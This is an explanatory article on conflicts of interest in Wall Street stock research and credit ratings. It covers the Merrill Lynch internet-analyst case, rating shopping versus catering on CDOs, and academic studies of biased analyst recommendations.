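The SEC also alleged that revenue from investment banking deals counted in analysts' evaluations, and therefore in their pay. According to its complaint, Merrill's research managers asked all the firm's stock analysts in November 2000 to report what they had contributed to investment banking that year. Blodget listed more than 52 completed or potential deals, and estimated that those his group had worked on since December 1999 had brought Merrill about $115 million.

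The SEC accused Blodget of fraud over only one company, GoTo.com. Merrill won a banking assignment from GoTo in September 2000 and began covering its shares in connection with that work. While Merrill was drafting its first report, a junior analyst objected in writing that small investors were losing their retirement savings because Merrill did not want to anger GoTo's finance chief. The analyst also called independence from the bankers "a big lie", although the banker involved had replied that the analysts could do as they liked.

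In April 2001 Blodget upgraded GoTo's shares at $11.57 and predicted that they would reach $18 or $19. They had passed $23 by May 22 and 23, when Merrill again recommended them as attractive. On May 25 Merrill's bankers learned that GoTo would probably choose another firm for its next share offering. Within hours an analyst had drafted a downgrade, and Blodget approved it with an obscenity about the company. Merrill published it on June 6, the morning GoTo announced its underwriters. The stated reason, that the shares had doubled and become expensive, was defensible, but it had been just as true two weeks earlier, when Merrill was still recommending them.

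According to the same complaint, the internet group sometimes vetoed banking deals when it could not support a favourable rating. Merrill settled with Spitzer in May 2002, paying $100 million and agreeing to stop rewarding its 800 analysts for helping to win banking fees (Clendenning, 2002, *Merrill Lynch reaches settlement*). As part of the wider 2003 settlement over stock research, Merrill accepted findings that its bankers had unduly influenced its research, but "without admitting or denying" them, according to a disciplinary document published by FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator.

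### What an email can prove

Merrill responded to the affidavit by saying that the attorney general had taken a few emails out of context. In a statement reported by Out-Law, a legal news service, it called emails "only one piece of a continuous conversation". Merrill had an interest in saying so, but the InfoSpace emails partly support its claim. On the morning that Blodget called InfoSpace junk, a colleague told him that the company's annual report was better than the press had suggested. Blodget answered "Phew" and suggested cutting the price target from $100 to about $30. The shares were then trading in the $20 range, and a rise from, say, $22 to $30 would be 36%, which is above the 20% threshold for Merrill's "buy" rating. So the emails contradict the $100 target much more clearly than they contradict the rating.

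In a June 2007 message on the Senate exhibit list, the sender accepted a fee for a CDO on the assumption that Moody's would seek "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". The list labels it an internal Moody's email, but the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, reported that a Merrill Lynch banker had written it to a Moody's analyst. Moody's later supplied the analyst's reply from the same day, in which the analyst wrote that "analytical discussions/outcomes should be independent of any fee discussions". The banker was trying to link the fee to the rating, and the analyst refused, at least in writing. However, the same analyst had earlier said that the rating probably could not be finalized until they had settled the fee.

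The investigators also chose which emails to publish. Spitzer's staff read 94,439 pages of Merrill's emails, according to Time's *Eliot Spitzer*, and naturally quoted the most damaging. But the Senate's exhibits include some lines that favour the agencies. In July 2007 an S&P employee wrote of having "never seen an organisation more ethical", and predicted that arrogance, not greed, would be its downfall.

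An email can be strong evidence of what one person thought on one day, which is what a fraud case needs. Blodget's "nothin" is damaging because he wrote it on the same day as the report and about the same shares. But a collection of bad emails doesn't show how many ratings were affected, since nobody counted the cases in which an analyst worried about a client but didn't let the worry affect the rating.

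### Who gets promoted

Career records avoid the problem of selected quotations because they cover thousands of analysts, whether or not those analysts wrote anything embarrassing. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, used the earnings forecasts of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokers between 1983 and 2000. They had no salary data, so they looked at moves between ordinary brokers and prestigious ones, such as Goldman Sachs, which usually paid analysts more.

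They scored each analyst's accuracy against others covering the same company:

score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) ÷ (number of analysts − 1)

If five analysts cover a company, the most accurate scores 100, the next 75, and the least accurate 0. Hong and Kubik measured optimism separately, as the share of an analyst's forecasts that were above the average of the other analysts' forecasts. They averaged each measure over three years, then estimated how it was related to an analyst's chance of moving, holding constant experience, employer, number of companies covered and several other factors.

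Accuracy helped analysts' careers. In an average year, 7.8% of analysts at prestigious brokers moved down to lesser ones, and being among the least accurate tenth added 4.8 percentage points to that risk. Optimism also helped, even between analysts of similar accuracy. About 2.7% of analysts at ordinary brokers moved up each year, and the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to do so, a chance of roughly 5%. The most optimistic analysts at prestigious brokers were also 38% less likely to move down. The most pessimistic tenth suffered no clear penalty.

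Optimism helped analysts' careers more, and poor accuracy hurt them less, when they covered more of their employer's underwriting clients. Among analysts who covered none of these clients, being in the most optimistic tenth cut the risk of moving down to a less prestigious employer by 1.7 percentage points. When such clients made up 5% of the companies an analyst covered, it cut the risk by about 3 points more. After 1995, during the internet boom, accuracy mattered less for keeping a prestigious job. Optimism seems to have mattered more, though that change could have been due to chance.

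Hong and Kubik think brokers rewarded optimists for promoting shares, which brought in underwriting and trading commissions. Optimistic analysts may also have been more persuasive, or better at getting access to executives, and employers may have valued those skills for their own sake. Hong and Kubik's data are for earnings forecasts rather than recommendations. Even so, an ambitious analyst could see which colleagues were getting the better jobs. Press reports at the time described a similar case at Merrill, where Blodget replaced Jonathan Cohen, who relied on valuation models and would not go along with the companies' own projections.

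Rating analysts could also leave for jobs at the companies and banks whose securities they rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts who later joined a company they had rated tended to have rated it too generously before they left. Kempf (2020) followed rating analysts into investment banks and found that the prospect of such a job can also make ratings more accurate. The two findings are compatible. Banks have good reason to hire people who judge securities well, so an analyst hoping for an offer from any of several banks may try to be accurate, but one who already has a particular employer in mind has a reason to rate it generously.

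## Can the published judgments be biased when every expert is honest?

Even if every expert at the agencies and banks had reported exactly what the evidence seemed to show, published ratings could still have been too generous on average, because issuers helped decide which ratings investors saw.

### Publishing the better of two ratings

Suppose two agencies each estimate how much of a CDO they can safely rate AAA, and the right answer is 70%. Each agency is correct on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of s. The errors are independent between agencies and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The issuer sees both estimates and publishes only the higher one.

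The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased here, so the expected inflation is half the expected gap. The gap has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and the average size of a normal variable, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Therefore:

expected inflation = ½ × √2 × s × √(2/π) = s ÷ √π ≈ 0.56s

With three agencies to choose from, the expected inflation is about 0.85s.

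| Standard deviation of each agency's errors | Inflation, best of two | Inflation, best of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 points | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 10 points | 5.6 points | 8.5 points |

If s is 5 points, the published AAA share averages 72.8% with two agencies. On a $300 million CDO, the extra 2.8 points come to about $8.5 million of bonds that should have had a lower grade. The effect shrinks if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes, and it halves if the correlation between their errors is 0.75.

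An investigator who saw all of one agency's estimates, including the unpublished ones, would find no bias. The agency's published ratings would still be too generous, because an estimate was published only when it was higher than a rival agency's.

Issuers could do this because they typically paid an agency only if it issued the rating, and before the 2010 reforms an underwriter could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep an unwelcome rating secret. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, said in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

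This arithmetic assumes that the issuer needs only one rating. If investors insist on two ratings and only two agencies exist, the AAA tranche can be no larger than the stricter agency allows, and honest ratings will be too cautious by 0.56s on average. If there are three agencies and the issuer needs two ratings, it drops the strictest agency, and the middle estimate sets the limit. That estimate is right on average, so shopping produces no inflation.

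In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used the same mechanism to explain why ratings became inflated when they did. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that issuers had little incentive to shop for ratings until securities became complex. Agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so a second opinion gains the issuer little. They disagree more about a complex one (a lower row in the table above), which gives issuers a reason to shop and perhaps also to make their securities more complex.

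Something similar could happen to stock analysts. Suppose five banks compete to take a company public, each honestly values it, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10%. If the company picks the bank with the highest valuation, that bank will on average have overvalued it by about 12%. Its analyst may then sincerely recommend the shares. Michaely and Womack asked finance professionals whether honest optimism of this kind or strategy better explained underwriters' recommendations. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2006) found that analysts' recommendations did not influence which bank won underwriting business, which is some evidence against the selection explanation. But banks also give companies private valuations when they pitch for a deal, and a company could choose a bank based on those.

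### Coming to believe the client's side

Selection can bias the published judgments even if no expert is biased. But experts may also lean without noticing, by giving more weight to arguments that suit the people they work with. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

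Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for this kind of bias in an experiment with 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. All four read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and seller each announced a valuation, and their agents either endorsed it or suggested changes. The buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

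Each agent also wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. The instructions were to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and any agent whose private valuation came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They had nothing to gain by slanting a report their clients would never read, so they probably believed their figures. A bonus for accuracy did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but there is no way to tell because every agent could earn the bonus. The bonus was also small compared with the agents' fees of around $9.

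The experimenters also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client for further business. The gap between sellers' and buyers' agents did not differ reliably across these arrangements, and it appeared even under the flat fee. With only 56 agents in six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

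Afterwards the agents estimated how much their role had changed their valuations. Sellers' agents said it had raised them by $0.89 million on average, and buyers' agents said it had lowered them by $0.13 million. These estimates added up to about $1 million, but the gap between the two sides' valuations was almost $8 million. In a follow-up experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

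These volunteers were mostly in their twenties and did not value companies for a living. Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from a large accounting firm, who judged five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company accepted its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The auditors had reason to be on their guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a scandal. But when they put their own values on the disputed items, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

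If these results carry over, rules like S&P's on fees solve only part of the problem, because an analyst who spends weeks working through a deal with a banker may come to see it the banker's way without thinking about the fee. This bias would add to the effect of selection. In the example above, if both agencies' estimates were 2 points too high, choosing the higher one would add another 2.8 points.

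### When reputation is worth less than the fee

Agencies answered such worries by saying that bad ratings would ruin their reputations. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) work out when that threat is strong enough to keep an agency honest. Their model no longer assumes honesty, and the agency will misreport if that is profitable.

In the model, a security is either good, and never defaults, or bad, and defaults with probability p. The agency privately receives a signal about which it is, and the signal is correct with probability e. An issuer will not buy a bad rating, so an agency that reports a bad signal truthfully earns nothing from the deal. If it calls the security good instead, it earns the fee but risks a default that exposes it. An agency that is caught loses its future profits, worth ρ. It therefore inflates the rating when

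fee > e × p × ρ

Suppose ρ is $10 million and the signal is right 90% of the time. If bad securities default 20% of the time, the expected cost of inflating a rating is $1.8 million. That is more than $750,000, the most S&P generally charged to rate a CDO, so the agency tells the truth. If bad securities default only 5% of the time, as they might in a housing boom, the expected cost falls to $450,000, which is less than the fee, so the agency inflates the rating. The agency has more reason to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings many deals, because losing that issuer would cost it more than one fee.

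The fee also depends on how trusting the investors are. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and ignore its ratings if it would give anything a good rating. Trusting investors take ratings at face value, so the more of them there are, the more an issuer will pay for a good rating. Bolton and colleagues think trusting investors are more numerous in booms, when people have less reason to check.

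The model also assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues call a "somewhat extreme" simplification. Years of litigation showed how hard this is in practice. If investors often cannot tell, the expected cost of lying is lower still.

Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* (2014) reaches a more favourable conclusion. In their model, concern for reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay, although some distortion remains because issuers can choose not to publish a rating. They think regulators' reliance on ratings probably did more harm than having issuers pay for them. Their model fits the three decades after 1970, when inflated ratings seem to have been rare, but it fits the years before 2008 less well. A model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet can account for both periods. In it, an agency may build a reputation by rating accurately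 and later exploit it by selling inflated ratings, and its incentive to do so grows as complex products bring in more of its income.

### Shopping or catering?

If issuers shopped among agencies that kept to their standards, a CDO with only one rating would often be one that another agency had judged less safe, so CDOs with two ratings should do better. If agencies instead loosened their judgments to match each other, a second rating would give investors little information.

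Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency had more downgrades, as shopping predicts. They were cautious about blaming shopping for the collapse, however, because most tranches in their data had two or three ratings.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite. They studied 2,790 CDOs with AAA tranches, issued between 1997 and 2007 and worth $1.8 trillion. Moody's and S&P had both rated 85% of the AAA debt by value. They checked whether each CDO had had an "event of default", meaning a breach of certain conditions in its prospectus, such as a missed interest payment. After allowing for year of issue, asset type and the yield investors demanded, the odds of such an event were 0.37 times as high for CDOs rated by just one of the two agencies as for CDOs rated by both.

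The two studies' findings differ partly because Benmelech and Dlugosz examined the tranches that CDOs had bought, while Griffin and colleagues examined the tranches that CDOs sold. Benmelech and Dlugosz's data also ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues' data ran to June 2010. Both findings could be right if issuers shopped for ratings of mortgage bonds and agencies catered on CDOs.

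The comparison also has weaknesses. Only 11% of the CDOs had a single rater, and they may have been unusual in ways the data do not capture. Most of the difference comes from CDOs issued in 2006 and 2007. Earlier CDOs with two ratings did about as well as the others or slightly better. Griffin and colleagues suggest that issuers may have sought two ratings for marginal deals, or sold those deals to less sophisticated buyers.

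Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. When they put each agency's assumptions into the same model, the resulting AAA shares differed by 6 percentage points on average. If issuers had published only the more generous rating, AAA shares would have been inflated by half that gap, or 3 points, assuming the two agencies were right on average. But most issuers published both ratings, and where both agencies rated a tranche and at least one rated it AAA, the other agreed for 96% of the debt by value. If both agencies had kept to their models, the AAA tranche would have been only as large as the stricter agency's model allowed.

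Instead, the stricter agency tended to move toward the more lenient one. Where S&P's model allowed 10 percentage points less AAA than Moody's, S&P's adjustment (the AAA share it granted beyond its own model) was about 7 points higher. In the reverse case, Moody's adjustment was about 3.5 points higher. An unusually strict model will produce both a large gap and a large adjustment whatever the agency's motive, so these estimates control for the CDO's risk according to each agency's own model.

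Such moves could be honest, because a sensible expert moves some way toward an equally competent rival who gives a different answer. But that expert should move down toward a stricter rival as readily as up toward a more lenient one. Moody's did not detectably move down, although in some tests the difference between its upward and downward responses could have been due to chance. S&P moved in both directions, more strongly upward in some tests but not in others. Griffin and colleagues think S&P moved both ways because bankers usually sized the AAA tranche to fit Moody's model, so S&P would have matched Moody's whether its own model was stricter or looser. The agencies also said that they rated independently, which is hard to reconcile with averaging their opinions.

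S&P and Moody's were each more likely to downgrade the CDOs whose ratings they had adjusted upward most, which should not have happened if the adjustments had reflected real strengths that the models missed. S&P also later cut its ratings further where it had originally seen more risk than Moody's. These downgrades were the agencies' own decisions, so they show that the agencies returned to their original assessments, but are weaker evidence that those assessments were right.

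Griffin and colleagues conclude that catering explains the CDO ratings better than shopping alone, but they do not treat the two as entirely separate. Agencies cater because issuers can shop for ratings elsewhere. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a CDO ratings team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one deal, which was particularly questionable. The banker took it to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

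### Does competition help?

Regulators had long hoped that more competition would make ratings better. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this on corporate bonds by studying the growth of Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than others.

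Where Fitch's market share grew more, ratings from S&P and Moody's rose and became less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Shopping is an unlikely explanation, because S&P and Moody's rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers were not hiding those ratings. Becker and Milbourn also found no sign that Fitch had expanded in industries where default was hard to predict, since companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where it expanded. They suggest that competition reduced the future profits S&P and Moody's could expect from a good reputation, which in Bolton and colleagues'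 model means a smaller ρ.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, attribute the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings to unobserved differences between industries, and find no link once they control for those differences. The effect of competition on corporate bond ratings therefore remains unsettled.

Evidence on competition among other kinds of expert is also mixed. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012), in an earlier version of *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, cite research in which competition among stock analysts reduced their optimism, and a new entrant improved the quality of insurance companies' ratings. But they also cite a study in which auditors did worse work when they had a close competitor. The difference may depend on who chooses the expert. A company hires its own auditor, so a competitor gives it another firm to switch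 to. Stock analysts can cover a company without being hired by it, so each new analyst adds an opinion that investors may hear. This explanation fits the insurance result less well if insurers also choose who rates them.

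## How was the bias in stock recommendations shown?

Analysts can cover companies that have not hired their bank, so researchers could collect a few hundred recommendations and check whether those from the companies' own underwriters turned out worse than the rest.

### The sample and the measure

Michaely and Womack made the best-known comparison of this kind. They studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 and raised at least $5 million each. They read about 1,000 comments on these companies in First Call, a service that sent brokers' morning research to professional investors, and recorded every new or changed recommendation in a company's first year on the market.

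Nearly half of the companies, mostly the smallest, received no recommendation at all. The rest received a total of 360, of which 214 were new "buy" recommendations. Analysts at the lead underwriter, the bank mainly responsible for pricing and selling the shares, made 112 of these, and analysts at other firms made 102. There were only three "sell" recommendations, none from a lead underwriter. Some of the other firms could have been junior members of the group of banks that sold the shares. If they also favoured the company, the comparison understates the bias.

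Michaely and Womack measured each share's excess return against American listed companies of similar market value, using a standard division of the market into ten size groups. They called the result the size-adjusted return:

size-adjusted return = (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + rₙ) − (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)…(1 + sₙ)

Here r is the share's daily return and s is its size group's daily return. If a share gains 10% one day and loses 5% the next, it is up 4.5%. If its size group gains 2% and then 1%, the group is up 3.0%, so the size-adjusted return is about 1.5 percentage points.

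### Before, during and after the recommendation

Michaely and Womack compared the two groups of "buy" recommendations over several periods:

| Average size-adjusted return | Lead underwriters' analysts (112) | Other analysts (102) | t-statistic of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% | 2.36 |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% | 1.55 |
| Through the next 3 months | +3.6% | +12.5% | 2.43 |
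| Through the next 12 months | −5.3% | +13.1% | 2.29 |

The t-statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much such differences vary by chance. If there were really no difference between the two kinds of recommendation, the t-statistic would be 2 or more, or −2 or less, about one time in 20.

A bank that wants to please a client has most reason to say "buy" when the client's shares are falling, so the period before the recommendation matters. Of the shares that lead underwriters recommended, 60% had lagged their size group over the previous 30 trading days, compared with 34% of the shares that others recommended. But when Michaely and Womack kept only recommendations from the first two months after each offering, the gap in average returns before the recommendation shrank from 5.7 percentage points to 2.4, with a t-statistic of 0.61, so the smaller gap could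 easily have been chance.

The three-day reaction was smaller for underwriters' recommendations, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The difference came closer to statistical significance when Michaely and Womack controlled for company size, timing and earnings news.

The strongest evidence of the three comes from the following year. Shares that underwriters recommended did 18.4 percentage points worse on average than shares that others recommended, and the gap was still 15.5 points after controlling for size, timing and industry. The median returns were −11.6% for the underwriters' recommendations and +3.5% for the others, so a few very poor performers don't explain the gap. Even so, 41% of the underwriters' recommendations beat shares of similar-sized companies, compared with 51% of the others.

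Michaely and Womack also sorted the companies by who had recommended them and measured two-year returns from the offering price. The 63 companies that only their underwriter recommended had an average size-adjusted return of −18.1%. The 44 that only other analysts recommended returned +45.0%, and the 41 that both recommended returned +33.6%. These gaps are bigger but harder to interpret. Nobody could have sorted the companies this way until a year after the offering, and other analysts tended to recommend shares that had already risen, so part of the 45% came before their recommendations.

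### Each bank compared with itself

Michaely and Womack also tested whether the banks that took companies public simply had worse analysts, or used the word "buy" more loosely for every company. For each of the 14 largest underwriters, they split the companies it had recommended into those it had taken public and those another bank had. Either explanation should affect both groups alike. At 12 of the 14 banks, the recommended clients did worse over the next year than the recommended non-clients.

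If being a client made no difference, each bank would be like a coin toss. Fourteen tosses can fall in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways. Twelve heads can occur in 91 ways, 13 heads in 14 ways and 14 heads in one way, which makes 106 ways to get 12 or more. The chance is therefore 106 ÷ 16,384, or about 0.6%. Michaely and Womack used an approximation instead:

(12/14 − 1/2) ÷ √(1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 14) = 2.67

The printed figure is 2.76, probably because two digits were swapped. The error does not affect the conclusion, and the exact calculation is more reliable with only 14 banks.

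The 14 results are not quite independent, because one bank's client was another bank's non-client and all of them came from the same two years. Michaely and Womack also reported how many banks showed the pattern, but not how large the gap was at each. The test also compares different companies. A bank could choose its non-client recommendations from everyone else's offerings, while its clients expected it to cover theirs. That would explain why it covered weaker companies among its clients, but not why it rated them "buy" when it could have said "hold".

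### What else could explain the pattern?

Some economists had expected underwriters to give better advice than anyone else, since they examine a company closely before selling its shares. Others thought underwriters' analysts might be too optimistic without meaning to be. This could happen through selection, where a company picks the bank that honestly values it most highly, or through anchoring, where the analyst stays attached to a value settled on before the offering. An anchored analyst who valued the shares at $18 at the offering would see a bargain at $14 but feel no need to recommend them at $28. In fact, 51% of underwriters' recommendations were for companies whose shares had fallen more than 20% since the offering day.

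| Explanation | Price reaction to the underwriter's "buy" | Returns over the next year | Each bank's clients compared with its non-clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters know more | Stronger | Better | Clients do better |
| Underwriters' analysts are less skilled | Weaker, if investors realise it | Worse | No difference |
| Selection | Weaker, if investors realise it | Worse | Clients do worse |
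| Anchoring | Weaker, if investors realise it | Worse | Clients do worse |
| Analysts deliberately favour clients | Weaker, if investors realise it | Worse | Clients do worse |
| What Michaely and Womack found | Weaker, possibly by chance | Worse | Clients do worse at 12 of 14 banks |

The results count against superior information and a difference in skill as explanations. The evidence for bias is stronger than the evidence for any motive, because deliberate favouritism and the two kinds of honest optimism all predict the same returns, so the results cannot distinguish between them.

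To investigate the motive, Michaely and Womack wrote to 31 business school graduates with at least four years' experience in investment banking or investment management, described the findings, and asked whether selection or strategy better explained them. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose strategy (all 13 investment managers and 10 of the 13 bankers). The bankers' answers deserve some weight because they went against their own side. But the poll measured beliefs, which years of stories about these conflicts in the financial press may have shaped. Michaely and Womack also told respondents that there was a bias, made them choose between two explanations that could both be true, and did not mention anchoring.

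### Comparing analysts on the same company

Other researchers looked for evidence on motive by studying more than returns. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts’ earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied seasoned offerings, in which a company that is already listed sells new shares. They collected 2,400 of these from 1989 to 1994. Where they could, they paired the lead underwriter's last recommendation before the offering with one that an unaffiliated analyst had made on the same company within 60 days. They found 436 such pairs:

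| Recommendation before the offering | Lead underwriters' analysts | Unaffiliated analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | 47.0% | 37.4% |
| Buy | 32.8% | 23.9% |
| Hold | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Sell or strong sell | 0.7% | 5.8% |

Because the comparison pairs analysts covering the same company, differences between them can't be explained by underwriters covering different companies. The two groups' forecasts of the current year's earnings were nearly identical, at 7.04% and 7.09% of the share price. Underwriters' analysts were slightly more optimistic about growth over the next five years, forecasting 21.3% a year against 20.7%.

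The groups therefore disagreed most where mistakes are hardest to prove. A forecast of this year's earnings can be checked within months, while a recommendation often comes with no stated time horizon or expected return. An analyst who wanted to please a client could therefore do so most safely in the recommendation. But Lin and McNichols point out that companies may also choose a bank for its long-term view, which would affect recommendations more than forecasts of the next year's earnings.

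Analysts often issue a recommendation and an earnings forecast at the same time. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, used this to distinguish sincere optimism from strategic optimism. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both. A strategic analyst has reason to inflate only the recommendation, since executives like to beat earnings forecasts and may prefer low ones. Lin and McNichols' results fit the strategic pattern better. However, *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* compares the same analysts' coverage of clients and non-clients, as the 12-of-14 test did for banks, and reports that both forecasts and recommendations were more optimistic for underwriting clients.

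The timing also leaves the cause of the optimism unclear. Lin and McNichols scored recommendations from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). The future lead underwriter's analysts were already more optimistic three years before an offering, averaging 2.26 compared with 2.46 for unaffiliated analysts. The gap widened from 0.2 to about 0.5 in the year before the offering and the six months after it, then narrowed back to 0.2 by the third year after it. The gap may have widened because analysts were courting the client, or because companies hired banks when the banks' analysts were most enthusiastic.

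Lin and McNichols did not find that clients lost money by following the affiliated advice. In the year after an offering, underwriters' "strong buy" and "buy" recommendations did less than a percentage point worse than unaffiliated ones, a difference well within chance. This result does not necessarily conflict with Michaely and Womack's, because the two studies measured different things. Lin and McNichols stopped measuring returns when an analyst changed the recommendation or dropped the company, while Michaely and Womack measured them for the whole year. Lin and McNichols also compared recommendations on the same set of companies, so their test would miss any tendency of underwriters to promote worse ones. And they studied seasoned companies, whose trading history leaves less room to mislead investors.

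Lin and McNichols did find one difference in returns. When an underwriter's analyst said "hold", the share price fell about 2.2 percentage points more over three days than after a "hold" from an unaffiliated analyst, as if investors took it to mean "sell". If companies had simply chosen the most optimistic bank, investors should have discounted its "buys" too, but they did not. Lin and McNichols concluded that underwriters' analysts were deliberately avoiding the word "sell".

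### How quickly analysts delivered bad news

O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005), in *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships*, used duration models to measure how long analysts took to change their recommendations. These models estimate the chance that an analyst who has not yet downgraded a share will do so in the next short period. Affiliated analysts were slower than others to downgrade from "buy" and from "hold", and significantly faster to upgrade from "hold". The researchers found the same pattern when they compared different analysts covering the same company and when they compared the same analyst's clients and non-clients.

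They argued that a company might innocently hire a bank whose analyst likes it, but would have no innocent reason to prefer an analyst who is slow to respond to bad news. The argument is good but not conclusive, because sincere optimism can also cause delay. Suppose two analysts say "buy" whenever they think a share is worth at least 20% more than its price. The share costs $50, and they value it at $75 and $62. Bad news cuts the price to $45 and both valuations by $10. The threshold is now $54, so the analyst who values the share at $65 still says "buy", while the one who values it at $52 has to downgrade. Both are applying the same rule honestly. Anchoring would cause a similar delay.

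Carapeto and Gietzmann (2004), in *Bias in Affiliated Sell Side Analyst Recommendations*, found that affiliated analysts in Britain were also slower to downgrade and faster to upgrade. They measured the time from each year's results announcement to an analyst's next change of recommendation. British listed companies had to appoint a sponsor, usually part of an investment bank, to advise them on communicating with the market. Researchers could therefore identify an affiliated bank at any time, without waiting for the company to sell shares.

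Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2005), in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, studied recommendations on 6,337 American companies from 1994 to 2000, including companies that had not recently sold shares. Analysts were more optimistic than the consensus about their banks' clients, but showed little sign of delaying downgrades after a severe fall in the share price. Perhaps a collapse in the price leaves little room for delay, whereas the slow downgrades in the other studies followed share offerings or annual results, when an analyst could more easily argue for patience.

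The same study contains some of the better evidence that analysts were responding to incentives. A given analyst was more cautious about companies owned mainly by institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds, which influence analysts' pay through their poll votes and trading commissions. Honest mistakes about a company should not depend on who owns its shares, unless large investors also make more information available about the companies they hold.

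### Did optimism win business?

Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm found that favourable recommendations did not help banks win companies' later deals. This counts against selection, but it is also a problem for the strategic explanation, since a bank would seem to gain little from optimism that wins no business. Analysts and their managers may have acted as if optimism did win business. Merrill Lynch, for instance, asked its analysts to list their contributions to banking business. Another possibility, which the finding does not rule out, is that companies expected optimism as a minimum. If every serious bidder for a deal publishes a favourable recommendation, none gains an advantage, but a bank that publishes an unfavourable one could still lose the deal.

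Ljungqvist and colleagues found that analysts at banks with a large share of the underwriting market and loyal clients also gave less aggressive recommendations than analysts elsewhere. These banks had more reputation to lose and probably less need to flatter any one client.

### Banks and independent firms

Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, compared investment banks as a group with research firms that did no banking. From January 1996 to June 2003, the independent firms' "buy" recommendations earned 3.1 basis points (0.031%) a day more than the banks', or almost 8 percentage points a year. The banks did better on "hold" and "sell" recommendations, by 4 points a year according to UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says* and by 4.5 according to the University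 of Michigan's *Buying stocks?*

Banks could get both results with analysts as skilled as everyone else's. Suppose an independent analyst and a bank analyst rank the same ten shares in the same, correct order. The independent analyst calls the best four "buys", and the bank analyst calls the best seven "buys". The bank's "buys" then have a lower average return because they include three mediocre shares. Its "holds" and "sells" look more accurate because there are only three of them, the worst shares, which on average do worse than the independent analyst's six.

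The banks' shortfall on "buy" recommendations came mostly after the Nasdaq stock index peaked in March 2000. Reluctance to downgrade clients would have hurt the banks' results most in a falling market, but so would covering more technology shares for unrelated reasons. A comparison between whole firms is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than the 12-of-14 test.

### A database whose past kept changing

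Many later studies took analysts' recommendations from I/B/E/S, a database sold by Thomson Financial. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of the database from 2000 to 2007. Records of past recommendations should stay the same, but between one copy and the next, 1.6% to 21.7% of the matched records (up to 97,582) had changed.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2008) describe the changes: some recommendations had moved to a different grade, some records had appeared or disappeared, and some had lost the analyst's name. Between the 2004 and 2005 copies, 92,244 of 450,225 records disappeared. Thomson attributed most of the problems to data-handling errors. It had also converted some old recommendations to new rating scales at brokers' request.

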